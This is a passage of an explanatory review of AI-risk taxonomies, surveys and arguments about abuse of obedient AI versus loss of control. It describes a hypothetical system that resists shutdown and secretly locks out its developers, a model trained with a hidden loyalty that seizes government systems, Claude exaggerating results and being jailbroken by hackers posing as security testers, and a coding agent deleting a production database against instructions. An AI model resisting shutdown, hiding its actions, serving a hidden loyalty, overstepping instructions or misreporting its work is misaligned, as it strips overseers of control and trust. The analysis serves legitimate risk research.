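| Timing | Does it happen before or after the system goes into use? | Before 13%, after 62%, other 25% |

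"Other" covers both unclear descriptions and mixed cases, such as harm that arises from people and AI interacting.

The most common combination, at 18% of the risks, is a person intentionally causing harm with an AI system already in use, as in fraud. The next most common, at 14%, is an AI system causing harm unintentionally after deployment. AI systems causing harm intentionally after deployment account for 5%.

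*The AI risk repository* suggests that regulators could use these figures to decide where to require training, for risks that people cause, and where to set technical standards, for risks that AI causes. Training might help a doctor who trusts a chatbot too much, but it would do little to stop fraudsters, and most of the risks that people cause involve intentional harm.

### Counting mentions

The second scheme has seven domains of harm:

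- discrimination and toxicity
- privacy and security
- misinformation
- malicious actors and misuse
- human-computer interaction
- socioeconomic and environmental harm
- AI system safety, failures and limitations

The domains contain 24 subdomains. Six of these bear most directly on abuse, rebellion and the loss of human worth or influence.

| Subdomain | Share of risks | Share of documents | Cause: human / AI / other |
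|---|---|---|---|
| Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | 6% | 51% | 72% / 11% / 17% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 5% | 60% | 76% / 14% / 10% |
| Concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits | 4% | 41% | 69% / 6% / 25% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human goals or values | 7% | 49% | 8% / 74% / 18% |
| Loss of human agency and autonomy | 3% | 34% | 26% / 24% / 50% |
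| Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | 2% | 32% | 48% / 35% / 16% |

About half of the documents mention AI that pursues its own goals, but only about a third mention lost agency, and about a third mention devalued effort. Lost agency also has the least settled cause. In half of its entries, the cause is unclear or is something other than people alone or AI alone. This fits the example of the pharmacist's country, where nobody in particular took away her role.

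These figures count mentions in the literature. As Slattery's team acknowledges, they don't measure how likely or severe a harm would be. An author who splits one risk into ten types adds ten entries to the database. Some groups also appear more than once. Laura Weidinger of Google DeepMind, for example, is the first author of three of the 74 documents. Copying a risk from one list to another can therefore raise its count without any new evidence for it.

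For such questions, the MIT AI Risk Initiative, which runs the repository, also has an expert survey on which risks could do the most severe harm and a tracker of reported incidents.

The coding is also uncertain. One person coded each risk, and the team hasn't yet tested whether outsiders would make the same choices.

### Systemic risks and their sources

*A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues, 2024) covers only harms large enough to affect a whole society or economy, following the EU's definition of systemic risk. It draws on 86 documents selected from 1,781 search results. Its main addition is to separate 13 categories of risk from 50 sources of risk. Job automation, for example, is a source, and economic disruption is a risk that can follow from it.

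Abuse has no category of its own in this scheme. Terrorists' access to AI and its use by totalitarian regimes are treated as sources that may lead to risks such as "warfare", "power" or the erosion of "fundamental rights". AI rebellion falls under the category "control", and deceptive alignment is one of the sources. The pharmacist's country might fall under "irreversible change", meaning lasting damage to social structures, norms and relationships.

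Sources and risks are sometimes hard to tell apart. Uuk and colleagues list "limited human oversight in decisions" as a source, but in the case of the pharmacist's town council, the lapse of oversight is itself the harm. The distinction still helps a government that wants to act early, because it can regulate a source such as surveillance without first deciding which harm would follow.

They also conclude that systemic risks usually build up gradually, like climate change. This describes unemployment or the loss of public trust well, but a nuclear war would also count as systemic and could be over in a day. They based the taxonomy on a rapid reading of the 86 documents and did not judge which risks are plausible. The taxonomy isn't an independent check on the repository, since Uuk and Slattery co-authored both papers.

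### Seven dimensions instead of one heading

Chin, whose treatment of intent came up with the debate about accidents, describes each risk along seven dimensions:

| Dimension | What it distinguishes |
|---|---|
| Intent | Deliberate harm from unintended harm |
| Competency | AI that succeeds at something people don't want from AI that fails at something they do want |
| Entity | Harm from people, from AI, or from both together |
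| Polarity | One agent from many interacting agents |
| Linearity | A simple chain of causes from feedback loops and cascades |
| Reach | Harm to those involved in an activity from harm that spills over to others |
| Order | Direct effects from later ones, such as political unrest after mass unemployment |

Competency is probably the most useful addition, because it separates a chatbot that invents a legal case from a system that escapes its developers' control. The *International AI Safety Report* classifies both as malfunctions.

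Coding risks by reach works less well. Chin defines harm as "internalized" when it falls mainly on those directly involved. Even an AI takeover that ends in human extinction gets this code, and so do biological weapons, although most victims of an engineered plague would have had nothing to do with it.

Chin compares a sudden loss of control to the Chilean coup of 1973, in which the army overthrew President Salvador Allende six months after his coalition had increased its share of the vote to 44%. The plotters in that coup were all human. A similar coup by an army of AI systems would be misuse if a general had ordered it and loss of control if nobody had, but the president might have no way of knowing which it was.

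### Four cases in two schemes

Three of the four cases are familiar: an official uses an obedient system to seize power, a coding system resists being shut down, and a society hands its work and decisions to reliable systems.

In the fourth, an engineer at an AI company secretly trains a model to put his family's interests first whenever it can do so unnoticed. The company, unaware of this, sells the model to ministries and banks. Two years after the engineer dies, the model has access to enough government computers to succeed, and it begins to lock out officials and transfer their powers to the engineer's brother, who never asked for them.

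The next table applies the published definitions to these cases. It leaves out reach because of the problem with Chin's coding.

| Case | Repository: entity, intent, timing | Repository: type of harm | Chin's other six dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| An official seizes power | Human, intentional, after deployment | Misuse, or concentrated power | Intentional, competent, human, one agent, linear, first-order |
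| A system resists shutdown | AI, intentional, before or after deployment | AI pursuing its own goals | Intent variable, competent, AI, one agent, linear, first-order |
| A society hands over its work and decisions | Human or other, unintentional, after deployment | Lost agency, or devalued effort | Unintentional, competent, entity variable, many agents, non-linear, order variable |
| A system acts on a hidden loyalty | Other, intentional, other | Misuse, a security attack, or AI pursuing its own goals | Intentional, competent, human and AI, one agent, linear, first-order |

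The official's coup is the easiest to code, because both schemes class it as deliberate harm by a person. The repository's coders would still have to choose between misuse and concentrated power as the type of harm.

The schemes differ on whether the system that resists shutdown intends the harm. The repository defines an intentional harm as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, including an AI's own goal. Its coders accordingly marked 51% of the entries on AI pursuing its own goals as both caused by AI and intentional. Chin leaves open whether a sudden loss of control is intentional, because the system only has to be competent enough to carry out its plan. The developers would not have intended the lockout.

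Chin's scheme is more informative about the society that hands over its decisions. Coders can use it to record that many parties contribute and that their choices reinforce one another, as when one firm's automation forces its rivals to automate too. They cannot record this with the repository's causal scheme. They could attribute the risk to the managers who bought the systems or choose "other", but neither code would show why no single manager could have stopped the process.

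The hidden loyalty is the hardest case to code. A person contributes to the harm before the system goes into use, and the machine contributes afterwards. The repository codes a risk that fits several answers as "other", so even a plot this specific becomes "other, intentional, other". Fewer than 2% of the coded risks have that combination. Chin's scheme can record a human and an AI acting together, but it has no dimension for timing, so it can't record the two years between the engineer's act and the takeover.

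The company's choice of a single heading matters because each one suggests a different remedy. If it chose "misuse", it would check its customers and ban the malicious ones, but its customers did nothing wrong and the engineer is dead. If it chose "AI pursuing its own goals", it would improve its alignment training, but the engineer sabotaged that training, and from his point of view the model is perfectly aligned. If it treated the case as a security attack, it would tighten control over who can alter a model. That might have stopped him, but it would do nothing about a model already at work in the ministries.

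A better approach is to code each step separately. The engineer's sabotage is human, intentional and before deployment, while the takeover is by AI, intentional and after deployment. Both entries are precise, and together they show that the company needs to protect its training process and monitor what its models do later. Chin's other method would also suit this case because it traces a risk step by step from hazard to harm. However, coding the steps separately counts one event twice, which would make percentages like the repository's even harder to interpret.

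### What AI researchers worry about

Surveys can show what worries the people who build AI, although the results depend heavily on the question. In the 2020 survey, AI safety and governance researchers assumed that a catastrophe had happened and judged how it had probably come about. Later surveys covered AI researchers in general.

The *Expert Survey on Progress in AI* questioned 2,778 researchers in 2023. More than half thought "substantial" or "extreme" concern was warranted about several scenarios, including more misinformation, stronger authoritarian control and worse inequality. Between 38% and 51%, depending on how the question was worded, saw at least a 10% risk of a result as bad as extinction. 68% considered good outcomes from very advanced AI more likely than bad ones.

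*What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger survey that asked a simpler question and gave a different impression. The team emailed researchers who had recently published AI papers, asked them "What one thing most worries you about AI?", and analysed 4,260 completed responses. They sorted the answers by hand, giving each up to three labels.

| Worry | Share of answers |
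|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Incorrect or inappropriate use | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Effects on jobs | 7.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.9% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Loss of skills | 2.3% |
| Disempowerment, or loss of agency or meaning | 1.0% |

O'Donovan and colleagues emphasise that only about 3% named existential risk. They conclude that researchers mostly regard AI as a normal technology, and criticise the 2023 survey for treating its respondents as experts who can forecast catastrophe. The criticism has some merit, since knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at predicting human extinction.

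The two surveys don't contradict each other. A researcher could put the chance of extinction at 10% and still name misinformation as the top worry, perhaps because it is already happening. The small figure for "existential risk" also depends partly on the labels, because "alignment and control" is a separate category. Together, the two categories could account for up to 7.4% of the answers, about as many as jobs. Another result fits poorly with the interpretation of AI as a normal technology: 51% of respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable, and only 24% disagreed.

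Abuse is a more common worry than rebellion in these answers, though the labels for abuse are also unclear. One answer filed under incorrect or inappropriate use calls AI a powerful tool that can be misused "in the wrong hands", which sounds like malicious use. Hardly any answers mention the loss of agency or meaning, but some people who worried about jobs may have been concerned about more than wages.

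The response rate was only 7.6%, and people with strong views may have been more likely to answer. Researchers answered the survey in June and July 2024, some time before the results were published and before most of the advances in AI agents and AI-driven research that now make loss of control seem less remote.

### Where the disagreements begin

People who disagree about a risk may have different facts, expectations or values. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) tried to find out which by analysing 493 episodes of the *Lex Fridman Podcast*, which features long interviews, many with AI researchers and executives. The study was first released in December 2025 and has since been revised.

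The study used language models to break each guest's argument into premises of five kinds: facts about the present, forecasts, causal claims, definitions and values. The models also filled in unstated premises. The study then paired optimists with pessimists, even if the two had never met, and looked for incompatible premises. It calls a disagreement a "root" if it doesn't depend on any other.

On existential risk, 40% of the root disagreements concerned causes and 26% concerned forecasts, both well above their shares of the premises in the arguments. Facts made up 39% of the premises but only 19% of the root disagreements. The AI pioneer Yann LeCun and Yampolskiy, for instance, both consider extinction unacceptable. LeCun expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and good AI systems to provide defences against bad ones, whereas Yampolskiy expects systems that modify themselves and argues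 that humanity gets no second chance after an existential disaster.

Nearly half of the root disagreements about jobs were over forecasts. Sam Altman of OpenAI and the investor Ray Dalio agree that automation will eliminate jobs. They differ on whether the gains will spread without government help, and on whether the people who lose out need urgent action even if people benefit on average.

The guests split differently over personal relationships with AI. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the companion app Replika, argues that conversational AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman doubts that comfort from an artificial partner is the same kind of good as comfort from a person, though he doesn't dispute her measurements. A third of the disagreements in this debate were about values, a larger share than values had among the premises. Definitions were also overrepresented among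 the disagreements, but the sample was too small for either difference to be statistically significant.

Podcast guests are not a representative sample of researchers or the public, and the reasons they give in an interview may not be their real reasons for a belief. Two human reviewers had no reservations about 196 of 200 extracted arguments, but that check didn't cover the later comparison of opposing arguments. Koçak and colleagues also didn't analyse abuse as a separate topic.

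Even so, their results suggest that evidence could narrow the dispute about rebellion more easily than the one about human worth. Experiments can test whether AI systems resist correction and whether monitoring catches them. A survey could establish that the pharmacist is well paid, healthy and bored, but two people who accepted all its findings could still disagree about whether she has lost anything that matters.

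## 2023–2026: abuse of AI that obeys its users

Most technical work to prevent AI rebellion is about alignment. If this work succeeds, AI will try to do what its users want, including malicious users. The philosopher Simon Friederich concluded in 2023 that aligned AGI would therefore itself be a catastrophic risk. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung have since examined how well his argument applies to the techniques companies use.

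### The argument, premise by premise

The argument concerns a system that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung call AGI, though most definitions would make it a superintelligence. There are four premises:

1. The system could dominate humanity if it tried.
2. If it is misaligned, it will probably try, because power helps with so many goals.
3. If it is aligned, the people who direct it could use it to dominate everyone else.
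4. Some of those people will eventually do so.

If all four are true, success and failure at alignment both lead to catastrophe.

An AI takeover depends more than a human one on the assumption that the system could dominate humanity. A president already has an army, a police force and officials who are used to obeying him. A system too weak to defeat humanity by itself might still be able to keep him in office. Dangerous abuse could therefore become possible before dangerous rebellion does.

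According to the power-seeking argument, a misaligned system would try to take over. The argument has serious gaps, and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung consider it credible but not established. Someone who rejects it can still accept everything they say about aligned systems, and would then have reason to worry more about abuse than rebellion.

Friederich defends the third premise by defining a completely aligned system as one that "tries to do what its operators want, whatever that is". Abuse on this scale may even require alignment, because a coup takes many coordinated steps and the president could not carry them out with a system that ignored half his orders.

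For the last premise, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think it plausible that no human deserves to be trusted with so much power. If many people can use the system, any one of them might try to subjugate the rest. If only a few can, they are more tempted to do so. Misalignment is mainly a problem until engineers learn to solve it, but an obedient system stays dangerous for as long as it exists, because its operators can change their minds, die, or lose elections to worse people.

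### Aligned with whom, and for how long?

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung take the danger of abuse seriously but deny that it follows from the meaning of "alignment". An aligned system pursues the goals of some group, and anyone in that group could use it against people outside the group, whose interests have no weight in its plans. If the group is a country's president alone, the rest of the country is exposed, but if it includes every being whose interests matter morally, nobody is outside it, so the danger does not follow from the definition.

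Alignment also comes in degrees. A system might be aligned well enough not to seize power, but not well enough to carry out someone's elaborate plot. Another partly aligned system might carry out one terrible act for a terrorist and still take over later for its own reasons.

It also matters whether a system keeps the goals it was originally given ("static" alignment) or follows its users' current wishes ("dynamic" alignment). Suppose a town trains a system to protect its river at its council's request, and a year later a corrupt council wants to dump waste there. A static system would still protect the river, while a dynamic one would help with the dumping. But an honest council might also change its mind, perhaps because the rules are ruining local farms, and then the static system would be misaligned. Static alignment makes long-running abuse harder but increases the risk of losing control.

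For these reasons, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe a trade-off that varies with the technique and the setting. The table summarises their view of four lines of research.

| Technique | What it does | Likely effect on abuse |
|---|---|---|
| Learning from feedback | Rewards answers that people, or another model, rate as helpful, honest and harmless | Helpfulness and honesty make the system more useful to criminals too; harmlessness works against this |
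| Representation engineering | Changes a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait such as honesty | Can strengthen dishonesty just as well, but only for someone with access to the model's internals |
| Corrigibility | Makes a system accept correction of its goals | Lets whoever controls the system give it new goals |
| Robustness | Keeps behaviour stable when inputs are unfamiliar or hostile | Makes the system harder to trick, with no obvious benefit to an abuser |

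Anyone who can type to a chatbot can try to get it to break its rules. Retraining it requires more access, and changing its internal activity requires the weights, which only the developer has unless someone steals or publishes them. The same technique may therefore be fairly safe in a closed product and dangerous in an open one. The developers of constitutional AI, a feedback method, acknowledged that their method makes it "easier to train pernicious systems".

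Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung argue that alignment techniques don't just fail to stop abuse but actively help abusers, by making AI predictable and useful. This is convincing for a coup, which needs a system that stays reliable for months. It is weaker for a terrorist who needs only a few correct answers, which a rather unreliable system might supply. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also discuss only a handful of techniques and call their conclusion speculative.

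A sufficiently capable system with the goal of resisting abuse could protect people from it. But few customers want an assistant that decides which orders to refuse, and a system that can refuse a tyrant's orders can also refuse a reformer's. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung suggest that giving AI less agency, meaning less ability to pursue goals on its own over long periods, could lower the risk of rebellion but also remove this protection against abuse.

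### Obedience and intentions

In the law article *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that states have a duty to regulate AI. They sort its possible outcomes by whether the AI is aligned and whether people control it, and they rank aligned AI under human control as the best outcome, one that promotes human flourishing. But the president's system also fits this category, since it is aligned with him and under his control. They ask whose values AI should have, but their categories don't distinguish a good answer from a bad one.

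A grid of obedience and intentions puts the president in a cell of his own.

| | The operator means well | The operator means harm |
|---|---|---|
| **The AI obeys** | Useful work, though careless orders can cause accidents and people can gradually lose their role | Abuse: the president stays in office by force |
| **The AI does not obey** | Rebellion: the coding system locks out its developers | The AI refuses and the plot fails, or it pursues an aim of its own and nobody is in control |

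The pharmacist's country belongs in the top left cell, where every company hopes its products will be, but the grid does not mark her loss of a say as a harm.

The bottom right cell contains both the best and the worst result of a malicious order. A model might refuse to help a poisoner, which is what its safety training was for. But if a general orders an attack and his drones choose their own targets, the result is worse for everyone, including him. Both systems are disobedient, so the grid puts conscientious and dangerous systems in the same cell.

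"The operator" is also often several people. When a customer persuades a chatbot to break into a bank, the chatbot obeys the customer and disobeys the company that built it. The engineer who secretly trained a model to favour his family is a harder case, because the company believed the model obeyed its customers while it was still serving the engineer's wishes after his death. Many operators neither mean well nor intend harm; a company may release a system despite alarming test results simply because it wants to be first.

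### Destroying and ruling

*Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin's report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, covers catastrophes caused mainly by human decisions rather than an AI takeover. Martin sorts most of them into war, totalitarianism and "decay", in which society becomes so fragile that extinction is more likely. Terrorists with new weapons come under decay because they make the world less stable. A totalitarian regime could instead make the world too stable, by making a bad order permanent.

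The people behind these disasters lack different things. Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that attacked the Tokyo subway, had money, recruits and the will to kill, but its weapons programmes had limited success. A superintelligence could supply the missing competence. A president already has experts and weapons, but he may lack people willing to use those weapons against their fellow citizens.

*AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three ways AI could remove that need, all of which involve AI doing what someone tells it to do. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. People who run an AI project could build secret loyalties into systems that others then buy, as the engineer did. Or a few insiders could have exclusive access to AI that gives them far better strategy, hacking and weapons design than anyone else has, and use it to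 build up power until a coup is feasible.

Martin considers totalitarianism severe but not very plausible, partly because totalitarian states have been rare. This may underestimate the danger, because past rulers all depended on large numbers of human helpers, and AI could end that dependence. Martin rates decay as plausible but less severe, except where it involves the spread of dangerous weapons, and ranks war as the biggest threat because there are clear ways it could cause mass destruction. Martin acknowledges that the scores rest on intuition, not rigorous evidence.

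### Measures that work against each other

To prevent a small group from making a weapon, a government needs to know what people are buying, asking and building, so it might need to monitor laboratories, computers and private messages. Martin takes seriously the possibility that such surveillance could be necessary, and lists its "mission creep" into permanent control as one route to totalitarianism. The president would then inherit a system for watching everybody that honest predecessors had built for good reasons.

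Controlling access raises a similar problem. If a developer publishes a model's weights, independent researchers can study it and no single company or ministry has a monopoly. But criminals can remove the safeguards, and nobody can recall the copies. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are unsure which effect is larger. As a compromise, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar propose sharing access to the most capable systems among several parties. This makes it harder for any one of them to gain a decisive advantage, but it also gives thieves more parties to rob or bribe.

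They also want AI projects to set rules against helping with a coup, and to enforce them on heads of government and company directors as well as ordinary users. This would address the weakness of most misuse policies, which have the owner police its customers and so don't guard against misuse by the owner. But a coup can be hard to recognise. If generals moved against an elected president, he would urgently need the military systems to obey him, and he and the generals would both claim to be defending the constitution. A system that had to choose between them would be exercising political judgement, which is close to what people fear from AI.

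Other measures should reduce the risk of abuse without making rebellion more likely. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung mention independent assessment before release, clearer liability, and agreements that slow the race between developers. They expect these measures to work better against abuse than against a sudden AI takeover. Laws and institutions can affect who gets access to AI and what people dare to do with it, but they can't restrain a system that is already strong enough to ignore them.

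A human coup could also make an AI takeover easier. A comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotter has to trust AI to seize power for him and can't easily use people to check it. If the system has hidden aims, he may be handing the country to it, and the officials who could have noticed would already have lost their jobs. The case would then count as rebellion in the grid, although it began as abuse.

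### Recorded cases

Reports of real abuse mostly concern spying, fraud and propaganda. In Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the company's own investigators describe how hackers used its model Claude. SecureWorld's *Anthropic* (2025), a trade-press summary, reports that the hackers targeted about 30 organisations in technology, finance, chemical manufacturing and government, and that the company attributed the campaign with "high confidence" to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

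Claude carried out 80–90% of the operation by itself, from examining the targets to collecting data, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps. Only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Claude also exaggerated some findings and claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, so the hackers had to check its results.

The hackers got past Claude's safety features by pretending to be a security company testing its clients' defences, according to *Anthropic Disrupts First Documented Case of Large-Scale AI-Orchestrated Cyberattack*, a memo by the law firm Paul Weiss. Claude did what these users asked, which its developer had tried to prevent. Training it to follow instructions more faithfully would not have helped, but a better ability to recognise lies, or monitoring of its actions across many conversations, might have.

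Propagandists have used AI too. OpenAI's report *AI and Covert Influence Operations* (Nimmo, 2024) describes secret campaigns from Russia, China, Iran and Israel that used the company's models. One Russian group generated short political comments for the messaging service Telegram, and an Iranian group generated and translated articles for a website. None of the campaigns seemed to have gained a meaningfully larger audience by using the models.

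AI let these groups produce text easily, but it didn't give them readers who trusted them. That was somewhat reassuring in 2024, but it would be less so if AI systems could also run a convincing news outlet and build its reputation over months.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung cite two studies from 2024 that found no significant difference between plans for an attack with biological weapons made by people who had only the internet and plans made by people who also had a language model. They also note that by 2025, tests by Anthropic and OpenAI had found signs that newer models do help. An attacker would still need equipment and laboratory skill, though a superintelligence that controlled robots might remove that obstacle.

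None of these sources can show how common abuse is. Companies report the campaigns they catch on their own products, so their figures would not include a careful criminal using an openly published model. They are even less likely to reveal abuse by a government that is their customer. The public record is therefore bound to contain more cases of abuse by hackers than by governments, regardless of which is more dangerous.

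### How well can AI persuade people?

A ruler who could talk people into supporting him would need less force. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) examines what makes a language model more persuasive. It reports experiments with nearly 77,000 people that tested 19 models in conversations about political issues.

Extra training for persuasion made models up to 51% more persuasive, and better instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring arguments to each person made much less difference. The most persuasive answers contained a lot of information, but the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

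A ruler might therefore not need a file on every citizen to sway many of them. A model that quickly produces plausible claims could be enough, even if some of the claims were false. But the participants in these experiments had agreed to have a conversation, whereas citizens who distrust their government can stop reading.

We can also learn little about coups from these experiments, because a plotter has to win over particular officers and officials who have a great deal to lose, while participants in an experiment risk nothing by changing their minds about a political issue. A superintelligence might be far better at finding what would persuade each officer or official, but some may refuse however good the argument is.

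The cases and experiments establish some parts of the argument about superintelligence. Some people, including some who work for governments, want to abuse AI. They can defeat safeguards by lying, and they already delegate much of the work to AI. But all of these abusers operated among rivals, police and other AI systems. The argument that such abuse could lead to permanent domination depends on the abuser having an enormous advantage in capability, which no case of hacking or propaganda has tested.

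### Is the danger the power itself?

The physicist and writer Michael Nielsen argues in *ASI existential risk* (2025) that the debate over who directs AI misses the basic danger, which is the power that superintelligence confers, whether people or machines wield it. He worries especially about "recipes for ruin", cheap and simple technologies that could kill most of humanity. Nobody knows of one, but if they exist, a system that greatly speeds up science would probably find them sooner, and the knowledge would be hard to contain.

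Nielsen considers an aligned AI's refusal to give out such a recipe an unstable safeguard, because armies, spies and open-source groups will all draw the line between safe and dangerous knowledge in different places. Such refusals are also cheap to remove. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars' worth of retraining made an open model much more helpful with dangerous biology.

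Nielsen also argues that much alignment work increases the danger. His main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which made ChatGPT polite enough to succeed. That success drew vast sums into the race for superintelligence. He believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction or something similarly bad more likely, though he desperately hopes he is wrong.

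Nielsen does not want misaligned AI. In a postscript, he compares alignment to a swimmer's arm strength: an Olympic swimmer needs it, but he will ruin his chances if he trains nothing else. Nielsen would rather see people strengthen governance and defences outside the AI companies, though he admits he doesn't know how to make this work.

Nielsen's own essay contains some support for the usual answer, that institutions deal with new dangers as they arise. Biologists who had been working towards "mirror" bacteria, which might escape the immune defences of many species, recognised the danger and publicly gave up the work. But they were a small group of experts who knew one another and valued their reputations, so their decision is little evidence of what would happen if anyone with a capable AI system could do the same research.

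People who put misalignment first reply that nobody could direct a superintelligence made with anything like present methods. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that such a system would kill everyone, whoever built it. On this view, neither the president nor the terrorist would get a usable weapon, because the machine itself would hold the power, and it is premature to ask who should control it.

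Paul Christiano, who helped develop learning from human feedback, answered the charge about the race in 2023. He thought other methods would have made chatbots useful anyway, and that holding the technique back would at best have delayed progress and made it more abrupt later. These claims about what would have happened are hard to check. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung add that alignment techniques could be worth using even if all of them made abuse more likely, provided they reduced the risk of a takeover by more than they raised the risk of abuse.

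How much of Nielsen's advice to follow therefore depends on how hard alignment is. If companies will solve it anyway because customers want obedient products, an extra researcher would probably do more good by working on the institutions that have to restrain the people who give AI its orders. If alignment is very hard and companies are likely to fail at it, moving researchers away from it could leave the world with AI that doesn't follow the rules, however good those rules are.

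## 2025–2026: AI rebellion studied as loss of control

Most researchers who study AI that acts against people avoid the word "rebellion". A rebel usually resents a master and wants to be free, but these researchers mainly argue that power helps with almost any goal, so an AI could seek it without either motive. Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* (2023), defines a "potentially rogue AI" by its possible behaviour, as an autonomous system that could act in ways catastrophic for a large part of humanity. In one of his examples, people ask an AI to fix climate change, and it designs a virus that kills much of the population because humans were the main obstacle and nobody had made clear enough what counts as harm.

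This definition covers more than rebellion. An AI built by a mass murderer to kill people would be rogue in Bengio's sense even if it obeyed its owner perfectly. Developers could also create something closer to an ordinary rebel by giving an AI a survival instinct like the one evolution gave animals, which Bengio advises against.

"Rebellion" also suggests that the rebels may be in the right. Some writers have kept this part of the idea.

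### Refusals and grievances

In *AI Rebel Agents* (2018), the AI researchers Alexandra Coman and David Aha define a "rebel agent" as a system that can oppose the goals or plans people give it, or the behaviour of others. They think this ability can make AI safer and more ethical. For instance, a warehouse robot might refuse to carry a heavy load over a floor if its sensors detect cracks that the person giving the order can't see.

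The main difference between the robot and the coding system that locked out its developers is that the robot refuses openly. Its operator knows about the refusal and can check the floor, override the robot or switch it off. The coding system hid its actions and took away its developers' ability to respond. Openness doesn't solve everything. A robot with a faulty sensor would refuse just as firmly, and Coman and Aha acknowledge that a rebel agent might justify itself deceptively. But a rule against secret resistance seems more useful than a rule against disobedience, which would also forbid a president's drones from refusing to fire on his opponents.

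In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein argue that the law gives AI systems a reason to rebel. It lets people switch off an AI system, retrain it and keep everything it produces. A capable system with goals of its own would have little to lose by resisting, so people who expected resistance would have good reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein compare this to a prisoner's dilemma. The invented numbers below illustrate such a dilemma, with the people's payoff first and the AI's second.

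| | The AI keeps the peace | The AI attacks |
|---|---|---|
| **People keep the peace** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **People attack** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

People do better by attacking whatever the AI does. They get 4 instead of 3 if the AI stays peaceful, and 1 instead of 0 if it attacks. The same is true for the AI, so both attack and get 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get from peace.

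Salib and Goldstein propose giving such systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue, so that humans and AIs can trade. If trade raised the value of peace from 3 to 5 for each side, neither would gain by attacking a peaceful partner. But a side that expected an attack would still do better by attacking, so rights would make peace possible without guaranteeing it.

The argument requires people to have something worth buying, but it doesn't require AI to be conscious or to deserve rights. A superintelligence that could do everything people do, faster and more cheaply, might gain more by taking their land and power stations than by trading for them. Owning property would also give it resources to use if it later chose to fight. Letting an AI own the hospital would do little to restore the standing of the pharmacist whom nobody needs.

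### How much control do people have to lose?

Researchers can study loss of control without deciding whether a system has a grievance, but they disagree about how bad a situation has to be to count as loss of control. The *International AI Safety Report* applies the term only when systems operate outside anyone's control and there is no clear path to regaining it. The EU's Code of Practice refers to people "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model".

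*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, shows how much these definitions differ. In one case, a coding system deleted an entire production database despite explicit instructions to change nothing. This arguably meets the Code's definition, because the user could not reliably direct the system, but it doesn't meet the international report's, because people easily regained control.

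A bill by US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal goes further than the Code. Read literally, it covers any system that behaves contrary to its instructions, including a chatbot that answers in French when asked for English.

Stix and colleagues worry that the lack of a clear definition will cause false alarms and make real warning signs harder to recognise. The strict definition also has a practical drawback, because by the time everyone agrees that control cannot be regained, the finding is of little use.

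They propose three degrees of loss of control instead. A "deviation" causes some harm but is fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage, and people can contain it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. "Strict" loss of control is as severe and permanent as possible, as in human extinction.

To find out which degree researchers have in mind, Stix and colleagues reviewed 130 works and found 40 scenarios that could count as loss of control. Only 12 were concrete enough for an estimate of the economic damage, which they converted into a score:

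score = 100 × log₁₀(damage in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

Damage of $550 trillion (5.5 × 10¹⁴), the maximum in the formula, scores 100. The border between deviation and bounded loss of control is $1.4 billion, a threshold adapted from a US government assessment of national risks. Its logarithm is about 9.15 and that of the maximum is about 14.74, so the border scores 100 × 9.15 / 14.74, or roughly 62. The least damaging of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores about 71, so all 12 rank above deviation. Four of them end in extinction.

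Stix and colleagues want to measure both how severe a harm is and how hard it is to stop, but they use the same damage estimate for both. A disaster that does enormous damage in a week therefore looks the same on their graph as one that does the same damage over decades. They also leave out human disempowerment because it is too uncertain, so the pharmacist's town council can't be plotted on the graph.

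Their practical advice doesn't depend on the scores. Researchers don't yet have a good understanding of which abilities or tendencies would lead a system to escape control, so Stix and colleagues would limit where it works, what it can access and what it may do without asking. The coding system acted against its developers after they had relaxed these restrictions. Such limits would also help against ordinary malfunctions, which could cause a loss of control even if researchers solved alignment.

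### Control that nobody gains

These definitions are all about control over AI. Chin and colleagues instead start from what people want to do, defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They point out that a farmer with a great harvest will still go hungry if he can't cook.

People can therefore lose control without any AI gaining it. Suppose the software that orders drugs for the pharmacist's hospital breaks down, and nobody remembers how to order them by hand. The hospital has lost control in this sense because it can no longer treat its patients reliably, but the software hasn't gained any control.

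Chin and colleagues say that anyone in control needs four things: the ability to set and change goals; the ability to observe, decide and act; enough capacity to deal with obstacles; and compatible goals across the parts of their organisation. Misalignment mainly threatens the last, so a hospital whose AI systems were all perfectly aligned could still lose control if its staff forgot how to check the stock.

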